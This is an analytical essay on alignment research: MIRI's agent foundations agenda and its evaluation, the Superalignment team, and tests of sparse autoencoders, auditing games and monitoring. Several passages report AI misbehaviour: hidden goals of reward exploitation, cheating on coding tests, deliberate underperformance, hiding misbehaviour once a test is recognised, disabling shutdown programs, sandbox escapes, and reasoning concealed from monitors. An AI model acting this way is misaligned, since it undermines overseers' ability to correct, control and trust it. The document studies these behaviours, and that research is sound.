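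The argument also shows at most that people need *some* good understanding of AI reasoning, which MIRI's kind of theory might not provide. Dewey gave about a 25% chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theory of this type to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest existing theories, such as AIXI (a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power), had apparently not helped, although two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work. Soares thought AIXI was a poor example because it combined ideas that the field already used. He pointed instead to the basic theory of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes, which engineers use.

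But those examples are all successful theories, and a fair comparison would also include theories of reasoning that never became useful. Dewey's evidence is also incomplete, because few people may have tried to apply such theories to real systems. His 25% was a rough judgement, and he said much of it came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the machine learning of 2017.

### Few advocates as evidence

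Dewey also considered that few AI researchers supported the agenda, fewer than he would have expected if it were very promising. Taking this into account, he estimated about a 20% chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming researchers did relatively little other alignment work.

Even if the whole fall from 25% to 20% came from the lack of advocates, Dewey was treating that lack as weak evidence. For example, a fall of this size would follow if a promising agenda had a 70% chance of attracting few advocates and an unpromising one had a 95% chance. The updated estimate would then be (0.25 × 0.7)/(0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.95), or about 20%.

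He thought MIRI's position outside academia and unfamiliar writing style only partly explained why researchers had ignored its work. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, and some had praised the theorem-proving paper. Academic researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including how to build an AI that accepts correction.

Dewey himself gave a good reason for caution about judging research by how few advocates it has. He was pretty sure that MIRI's decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, was a very significant step forward for philosophy, yet it too had far fewer professional advocates than he would have expected. He blamed communication and social dynamics, because a very small number of philosophers had seriously evaluated the work and thought well of it, and he knew of no good objections. Highly reliable agent design had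 no comparable endorsement, so he did not explain its shortage of advocates the same way.

The very positive review of logical induction came close to that endorsement, so by Dewey's own reasoning, the lack of other advocates should have counted for less. But the reviewer could have admired the mathematics without believing it would apply to advanced AI, and Dewey's doubts were mostly about whether it would apply.

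The advisers might also have shared a blind spot. A reader of Dewey's essay pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. The same reader found no sign that Open Philanthropy had used comparable advisers who were likely to be critical for its grant to OpenAI, where two of its usual advisers worked. Others replied that Christiano had begun by working on MIRI's approach and knew it about as well as anyone outside the institute. Of the four, he had also thought about these problems the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

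### From 20% to 10%

Finally, Dewey took other alignment research into account. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If they succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little. This lowered his estimate to about 10%, which he considered the relevant figure for a funder.

Dewey's figures are consistent only if the theory is sometimes useful even when the alternatives succeed, or if its chance of helping rises when they fail. Suppose the alternatives have a 75% chance of success. If the theory had a 20% chance of helping if they failed and none if they succeeded, its overall chance would be 0.25 × 20%, or 5%. Dewey could have reached 10% by giving the theory a 40% chance of helping if the alternatives failed. That would be reasonable if they failed because people did not understand reasoning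 well enough, but he did not say that this was his view.

A reader objected that Christiano's version of the alternative looked better partly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were more concrete and so easier to criticise, and that MIRI's approach would eventually run into many of the same problems. Companies have since made training on human examples and feedback a standard part of building AI, so Dewey was right that this approach would fit the systems people would build. Dewey also hoped that a harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that humans endorse, but companies also train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, without anyone approving each step.

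Dewey did not think a 10% chance made the research a bad investment. He thought the work was less useful than other research for attracting people to AI safety, but also less likely to be funded by others. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea. One reader thought that as many people as possible should work on anything with a 10% chance of being essential to humanity's survival. Dewey's figure was for the chance of significant help, a weaker claim, and the reader's rule leaves out what those people could achieve elsewhere.

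### The 2017 research push

In the same year, MIRI began a different programme, which it described as exploring new research directions while continuing to work on agent foundations (MIRI, 2017). It kept most of the details private. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the researchers wanted practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used to train neural networks.

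Soares wrote in that update that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow given how soon he expected AI to become extremely capable. He and many colleagues still had some hope for the theory, and some of them tried to rescue the work.

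This was not the failure of the research that Open Philanthropy had reviewed. MIRI continued that agent foundations work alongside the new project, and in 2020 it highlighted two results from its public research. Scott Garrabrant had developed a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had developed a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

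The failure does count against one belief Soares mentioned in 2016, that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI comes first. The 2017 project was a well-funded attempt to do something like that, and it did not produce an alternative to gradient descent. There is now less reason to hope that agent foundations would help by steering people towards a different kind of AI.

### Agent foundations after MIRI

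After 2020 MIRI spent two years looking for better plans, during which it made no effort to expand its agent foundations team. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) explained that it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public had responded to warnings about AI better than it expected. MIRI (2024) then announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), team member Abram Demski wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he was out of a job.

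One reader of MIRI's June newsletter was puzzled by the decision. MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and the reader pointed out that the purpose of a halt is to use the extra time. Research on problems MIRI still thought people had to solve seemed an obvious use for it. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". That judgement covered every agenda, so it does not show that MIRI had come to think agent foundations was worse than the others.

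In 2026 agent foundations has no dominant institution. Researchers work independently, like John Wentworth, or in small groups such as Dovetail. Iliad planned its third conference on the subject for March 2026. Richard Ngo, who once gave Soares's view of alignment about a 20% chance of being right, now works in the field too. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he argues that more practical alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety". If he is right, Dewey's comparison left out a harm done by the alternatives, because it considered only how much each approach would help with alignment.

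ARC has also encountered the problem behind logical induction. In ARC's example of whole numbers, arithmetic determines the average score, but calculating it exactly takes a great deal of work, so estimating it requires reasoning under logical uncertainty. Because ARC uses different methods, its work supports MIRI's choice of problem more than MIRI's solution.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A research team can also close for reasons that have little to do with its ideas. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to have AI do most of the alignment research, which is much the same plan Leike supports today.

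In December 2023, the team published a well-known experiment in which it used a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to supervise the training of the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor. The team offered this as an analogy for humans supervising an AI more capable than themselves, and listed important ways the analogy fails.

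OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year project, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had come to prioritize products over safety. None of this shows whether an AI can do good alignment research.

The end of a programme is evidence against it only if a good programme would have been less likely to end that way. MIRI's leaders stopped concentrating on the 2017 project because they had lost hope in it after several years of work. That is fairly strong evidence against the project, since they had strong reasons to want it to succeed. The agent foundations team left an institute that no longer expected technical solutions to arrive in time, which is much weaker evidence about the team's research. Superalignment's end is some evidence about OpenAI's priorities but almost none about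 whether the plan was good.

### Were the reviewers right?

The reviewers were mostly right about the papers they read. Soares agreed that neither of the two papers behind logical induction was particularly compelling on its own. But largely because MIRI had requested confidentiality, no outsider had reviewed its strongest work, the result that later impressed an outstanding researcher.

The advisers' forecast about deep learning looks good so far, though it is too early to call it correct. Ten years into the 20-year period they considered, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, and logical induction plays no visible part in how companies make them safe. They had good reason to expect this in 2016, when deep learning was already advancing quickly.

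It is much less clear whether Open Philanthropy was right that other research had more potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI. No rival agenda has aligned a superintelligence either, and MIRI never expected quick applications. Suppose we start with Dewey's 10% chance that MIRI's agenda will eventually help. If an agenda that will eventually help had a 20% chance of producing a practical application by now, and one that will never help had a 1% chance, ten years without an application would lower the estimate only to about 8%.

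The funder's caution also does not seem to have caused the slow progress. In 2016 Soares said that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time on fundraising. By 2020 MIRI was spending more than $7.4 million a year, and Open Philanthropy gave it $4.38 million that year. Much of that money paid for the 2017 project, however, so it does not show what the same amount would have achieved in agent foundations.

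Dewey said in 2017 that he would be most likely to change his mind if someone used one of these theories to diagnose or fix a problem in a real AI system. He suggested starting with AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players. The rules of Go determine who will win from any position if both sides play perfectly, but no computer can work this out, so AlphaGo has to estimate it. A theory of logical uncertainty that could predict where such a program's estimates go wrong would be better evidence for the agenda than any review of its papers.

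## Tests of interpretability methods on current models

Interpretability researchers can already run the kind of test Dewey wanted for agent foundations, because the networks they study exist. They can choose a practical task, try their method on it and see whether a simpler method does as well. Since 2024 they have repeatedly tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of their main tools, in this way, and SAEs have lost most of the comparisons. In 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs and then stopped aiming for a complete understanding of networks. Other researchers think that goal is still worth pursuing, with or without SAEs.

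### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Researchers would like to read this activity one number at a time, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, known as superposition, is that the model has more concepts than numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across the whole list. The activity *x* would then be a sum of a few directions:

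*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *aₘfₘ*

Each *f* is the direction of one concept, and each *a* is how strongly that concept is present. Nearly all the *a*s are zero at any moment.

An SAE is a separate, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. In the usual design, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the SAE turns *x* into a much longer list *z*, often 32 times as long, in which most entries are zero. It then builds an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*, by adding up one learned direction for each entry of *z* that is not zero. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

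‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*zⱼ*|

The first part, the reconstruction error, measures how far the approximation is from the real activity. The second part penalizes using many features, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. To learn what a feature stands for, researchers look at the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Early SAEs had features for legal terminology and DNA sequences.

An SAE can score well on this measure with the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "red" as the direction (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), and its activity for a red square is (2, 2). An SAE with those two features rebuilds the activity exactly, with a penalty of (2 + 2)*λ* = 4*λ*. An SAE with a single "red square" feature, pointing halfway between them, also rebuilds it exactly, but with a penalty of only 2.83*λ*. The second SAE gets the better score on red squares, although the model has no "red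 square" feature.

### Good scores without the right features

In 2024 researchers mostly judged a new SAE by its reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity (how few features it used at once). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) consider their own work of this kind at Google DeepMind a tactical mistake. They had found designs that lowered reconstruction error but could not say what a lower error meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been a wonderful result, but nobody knew how much error an SAE could have and still be useful.

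Korznikov and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data whose true features they knew. They made up 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added together about 20 of them to make each sample. They made the most common features appear in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, to imitate the mix of common and rare concepts in language. Four leading types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%.

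The features found with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were nearly all common ones. An SAE can reproduce most of a model's activity by handling common features well, so training does little to make it learn the rare ones. This is a serious weakness in a safety tool, because an intention to deceive might appear in very few of the texts an SAE learns from.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping part of each SAE random. For example, they fixed every feature's direction at random, or fixed at random which inputs would activate it. On a test of how well a language model could describe the features, these SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test of changing one fact about something without disturbing others, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. If a partly random SAE can pass these tests,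 passing them is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

One version was less random than it sounds, because it let each direction move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 would mean an identical direction). If *r* is the starting point and *f* is a real feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* meets that limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with *f*. Some of this version's success could therefore reflect real learning.

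Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six of the tests in SAEBench, the standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). On some settings, two of the tests gave SAEs worse scores the longer they trained. The average correlation between the tests' rankings was 0.44 for SAEs of very different designs, but only 0.08 for slight variants of one design. Researchers usually compare slight variants, so those who adopted the top scorer may often have based their choice on noise.

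### Detecting harmful requests

In results published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use SAEs to detect when a user was asking a model for help with something harmful. They chose a task that people would care about even if they had no interest in interpretability.

A common tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activity like the one Nanda used on the Othello network. Researchers train the weights on labelled examples. An SAE probe uses a few SAE features instead of the raw activity. The team predicted that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can rely on any accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, whereas a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to use the relevant ones.

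The team trained its probes on 4,046 requests. Some were harmful requests inside "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a role. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 unfamiliar requests came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat dangerous text in capital letters.

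The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored over 0.999 on unfamiliar requests. An SAE probe with one feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on the training examples and on similar new requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, which was the opposite of the prediction. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

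The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. These scored about 0.002 lower than probes on the real activity for familiar requests and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered for familiar requests, so a researcher who tested only those would have missed the loss.

Smith and colleagues could not say why their prediction had failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may not have learned the right ones. The SAE may also have had equally good features for accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should lead to a better probe. Their SAE had also helped them improve the rival probe, because a feature for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed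 this and other accidental clues before comparing the probes.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, so their result depends less on the choice of any one task. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on new examples. With plenty of good data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other.

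On eight of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the data between training and testing. For instance, they trained probes to spot the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then tested them on another language. Ordinary linear probes generally did better than SAE probes here too. One feature in the SAE's living-room probe responded to objects used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features raised the probe's score by 0.024, so irrelevant features were one cause of its weaker performance.

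These two studies are not fully independent, because they shared two researchers and both mainly tested Google DeepMind's SAEs on versions of the same model. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main results on a model from Meta. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that newer SAE designs had lower reconstruction error but did no better on the tasks people cared about.

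### Stronger baselines

SAEs have outperformed other methods in some comparisons. In Adam Karvonen's test, they were better at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use, when labelled data was scarce. In another study, they were better at spotting personal information, though not in English-only data. But regular expressions are a fairly simple concept of the kind SAEs are likely to capture, and the tasks that matter for safety rarely involve concepts that simple.

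How well an SAE compares with another method can also depend on how much effort researchers put into the other method. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Some results favouring SAEs for text classification came from comparing them with probes that used only the last word's activity. When other researchers added probes that used the whole text, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that the studies also used different data and models, so the weaker probes may not explain the whole disagreement.

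SAEs have also done badly at changing models. In 2024 Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget knowledge useful for bioweapons by holding the related SAE features at fixed values, but simpler methods worked better. In a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the best method without an SAE scored 84.5, while the comparable SAE method scored 42.3. Both methods used the average difference between the model's activity in one language and in others, but the first measured it in raw activity and the second in SAE features. They also acted on different layers, so the gap in scores does not measure the effect of the SAE alone.

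### Looking for hidden goals

A probe needs labelled examples, so people have to know what they are looking for. SAEs should have a better chance of finding things nobody thought to label. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the way people scored its answers, and not to reveal that goal. Four teams of researchers who did not know the goal then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. SAEs were among the tools that could uncover the goal.

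This is one of the best tests of interpretability so far, because the investigators had to understand something about a model and could be plainly wrong. But Nanda and colleagues point out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents about the behaviour. Some of the investigators' solutions were in effect elaborate text searches, and ordinary semantic search turned out to be a good baseline. One of the game's designers concluded that finding the goal was less impressive evidence for SAEs than it had seemed. A developer worried about a real model might have no such documents to search.

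Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

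| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Having it write the user's messages, with a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Starting its answers for it, with a helper AI | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Reading transcripts from another auditing system | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

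None of the three most successful tools examines the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped a great deal with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs without an extra tool and in 8 with an SAE, because features about regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about those subjects. Two of the methods using a helper AI did better still, discovering the bias in 15 runs.

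The agent sometimes failed to follow up on useful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, though it might also learn more from ordinary questioning.

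The results also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. In a separate game, investigators who could only chat with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Nobody knows which of these artificial cases most resembles a future model that hides its aims.

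### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic used interpretability on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. Anthropic's tests put the model in invented situations meant to elicit misbehavior, such as deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved on one set of 100 prompts, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved about 11% of the time. But more than 80% of the new model's answers also included a remark that it seemed to be in a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that people are testing it, could have explained the perfect score.

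According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one and found that features for fake or fictional content had become much more active on these tests. They then tried to keep the model from treating the situation as artificial, using ten SAE features and four simpler "contrast vectors". To make one of these vectors, they recorded the model's activity on the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activity on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Steering the model away from this vector pushed it towards treating a scenario as real.

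All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Most left misbehaviour at zero or raised it to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Pushing the model's activity equally hard along ten random SAE features produced no misbehaviour, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

The increase was evidence that the original tests had made the model look safer than it was, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The model took no bad actions in 100 trials before steering, but its true rate could have been as high as about 3%. The 8–9% figure is also the largest of 14 results, and picking the largest tends to exaggerate an effect. In another set of tests, on financial crimes, steering produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic could not rule out that its directions mixed awareness of testing with something related to ethics, in which case steering changed both.

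SAEs helped researchers notice the problem, but Nanda and colleagues emphasise that SAEs were no better than contrast vectors at suppressing it. Anyone could write the sentence pairs for those vectors in a few minutes, whereas many people had spent years developing SAEs, partly hoping to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one. In longer simulated conversations, one SAE feature and one contrast vector each increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

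### The pragmatic turn

Nanda and colleagues use the Sonnet 4.5 case as a template for their new approach, which they announced in December 2025. A project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help to make advanced AI safe, such as learning whether a model is scheming. Researchers can seldom test such a goal directly, so they choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models. They should ask whether success at the task would make them believe they were closer to the goal. Lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test, while finding a hidden goal that someone else has planted passes it fairly well.

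The team also tries simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They had explained the behaviour without examining the model's internal activity. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

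Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is promising. After that, researchers have to look for a proxy task on which their discovery makes a difference. If they cannot find one, the team advises them to extend the time at most once. It allows longer for naturally slow work, such as designing new kinds of network.

The team thought that partial understanding had already produced useful results, that full understanding still seemed far off, and that powerful AI might arrive soon. It did not claim to have shown that full understanding is impossible, and it wanted some researchers to keep pursuing it. It also still regarded SAEs as useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

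Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks and now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He says this is partly because the work is needed now. Like Pachocki, he worries about relying on models' written reasoning, because models increasingly solve problems without it. Anthropic also has real incidents to investigate. These are good reasons to do practical work now, but they are not evidence that fully understanding networks is unachievable.

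### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects very powerful AI to look quite different from current models. He argues that someone who knows why an alignment method works has a better chance of predicting whether it will work on a new kind of system, or at least of getting some warning before it fails. He compares other methods to changing the settings of broken software until it runs, without learning when it will break again.

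Gao also says that ambitious research has good measures. One way to test an explanation of a feature is to predict the feature's activity from the explanation alone, replace the real activity with the predictions, and see whether the model still works. Another is to identify a circuit, a small set of parts supposed to produce some behaviour, and disable everything else. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen components, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's group has explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it had trained to be easy to understand, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage.

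Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures Gao knows of. He takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for progress, and recommends using weaker measures and gradually making them stricter. The strictest measures keep researchers from claiming success too early, but they can't show which of two methods is better when both score zero. Researchers still have to choose a method by some weaker measure, and reconstruction error was a weaker measure too. Gao's tests are harder to pass by accident than reconstruction error, because a wrong explanation should usually damage the model's performance.

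One reader of Gao's essay doubted that his goal made sense. Answering any question about a model with certainty would require knowing that no hidden structure anywhere in it could change the answer, and a large model contains far too much detail for that. If Gao would accept a less certain answer, the reader saw little difference between his goal and the pragmatic one. The reader still wanted the research to continue because it might carry over to very different AI systems.

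Another defender of the ambitious goal argued that if developers use a practical tool's warnings to correct a model, they may train it to hide its thoughts from the tool. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behaviour could fix that instead. This is a good argument for pursuing the ambitious goal, though it assumes that someone will reach that understanding before it is needed.

SAEs might also have failed because they were the wrong route to full understanding. In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition. He found that improving the design of an image-recognition network raised the share of easily understood neurons in its last layer from almost none to 99–100%. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in much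 larger models by studying them directly. If he is right, the ambitious agenda can drop SAEs and keep its central assumption. Lakatos would allow this defence if it led to new predictions that came true.

### Discovery, complexity and baselines

Richard Ngo objected to the pragmatic team's habit of asking how each project would help. He thinks that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. He fears that a scientist who considered only work likely to be useful within ten years would avoid the most important questions. He added that he had more serious complaints about other safety research than about pragmatic interpretability.

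Newton, Darwin and the revival of neural networks were all chosen as examples after they had succeeded. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the greatest breakthroughs, but they think interpretability already has too much of it because researchers enjoy it. Their rule lets researchers explore an idea before they can predict its use, provided they find some test for it afterwards. The two-week limit is harder to defend against Ngo, because Darwin's work took so long that he would have had to extend the limit many times.

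Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of important safety problems. In May 2025 he and Laura Hiscott gave his reasons in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers. They doubted that anyone could compress the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes, into a paragraph a person can hold in mind. A short explanation, they argued, would leave out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They compared tracing individual neurons to forecasting the weather by following every molecule of air.

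They also listed earlier methods that had seemed promising and then disappointed. One method highlighted the parts of a picture that seemed to matter to a network's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the highlighting barely changed when they replaced some of the network's layers with random values. Korznikov and colleagues later found something similar with partly random SAEs.

The record supports Hendrycks's warning better than the argument about compression does. An explanation of one behaviour, such as why a model deleted a file, could be short even if the model is enormous, and nobody needs a paragraph that explains the whole model. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) adds that biologists study organisms they did not build and are not discouraged by complexity. Yet Potts, an enthusiast for the field, could not name a clear case in which interpretability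 had made AI safer. He wrote this in August 2025, shortly before the Sonnet 4.5 investigation, which is a reasonable candidate for such a case.

Hendrycks recommends studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons instead of small parts. The contrast vectors that matched SAEs on Sonnet 4.5 work this way, as does the method that scored 84.5 in the language test. His approach has therefore done well on the practical tasks so far, but these involved changing or detecting something researchers could already name.

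A critic of the pragmatic approach argued in 2026 that its two standards conflict. It expects researchers to study a model's insides, which takes extra effort, and also to beat simpler methods that skip this work. Under both standards, the critic argued, only projects that improve a score will survive, whether or not they lead to any understanding. The critic's example was a tool that uses one language model to describe another's internal activity in words. Such a tool may be useful for monitoring, but it can describe thoughts that are not there, and nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which part of the description.

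The critic is right about the danger, as AuditBench illustrates. A funder who supported only the tools that did best on it would pay for better prompting and learn little about how models work. But without the comparisons, researchers would be back where they were in 2024, when they spent months improving a measure without learning whether SAEs were any good. Nanda and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which a project meant to produce understanding can use a surprising, checkable prediction about the model as its proxy task. A baseline then has to make the same prediction to win.

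### What a lost comparison shows

A lost comparison counts most against a tool when its supporters had predicted a win. Before seeing the results, Google DeepMind's researchers expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar data and explained why. Suppose someone gave SAEs a 40% chance of being the great advance people hoped for. If a great advance would lose a series of tests like these 10% of the time, and a lesser tool 80% of the time, the losses reduce that chance to about 8%.

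The same losses are much weaker evidence against the ambitious agenda, because full understanding might come from another tool. Suppose the agenda had a 30% chance of success, and SAEs had a 60% chance of losing if it will succeed and an 80% chance if it won't. The losses then lower the agenda's chance only to about 24%. Several failures by unrelated tools would lower it further, so Hendrycks's list of past methods is more relevant to the agenda than any single SAE result. A tool's failure hardly hurts pragmatic interpretability, since its researchers can use whichever tool wins.

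Some of the SAEs' losses show little. When a linear probe already scores over 0.999, an SAE has almost no room to do better. In the language test, the two methods acted on different layers. Tests with plenty of labelled examples also don't measure what SAEs seem best at, which is helping researchers notice things they had not thought of. The fairest test of that is an auditing game in which neither the investigators nor the training data give the answer away.

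### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

A proxy task can become useless without its scores dropping. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 were supposed to show how it would behave in real use. As the model got better at recognising tests, the tests increasingly measured that ability instead, and the score became perfect. A sudden perfect score is a good reason to check a proxy, because a real solution and a broken test would both produce one.

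Researchers can make this problem worse by working hard on the proxy. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that catches a model's lies only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". Developers could raise its score on such cases to nearly perfect, and it would still miss a model that planned its lies without writing the plan down. Nanda and colleagues recommend regularly asking how a proxy might differ from the goal, and changing the proxy when improving it no longer helps achieve the goal.

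It also helps to test a proxy on cases where the answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues did this with made-up features, and Chanin did it by checking whether scores improved as an SAE trained. Auditing tools can be tested in the same way on planted behaviours. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activity, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. A tool that passes every auditing game with planted goals could therefore still fail on a model that acquired a goal by itself.

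## What the behaviour of deployed models can settle

Evidence from deployed models avoids one weakness of the auditing games, because nobody planted hidden goals in the models that companies now release. Whatever these models do wrong comes from their ordinary training. In 2026 developers and governments reported both better test results and several serious incidents. Optimists and pessimists about alignment accept most of these facts but draw opposite conclusions from them.

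### Test results and incidents in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply to use (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had tested whether the model would stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and systems a model can reach. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it escaped less often than earlier models in these controlled tests.

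The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of the runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching.

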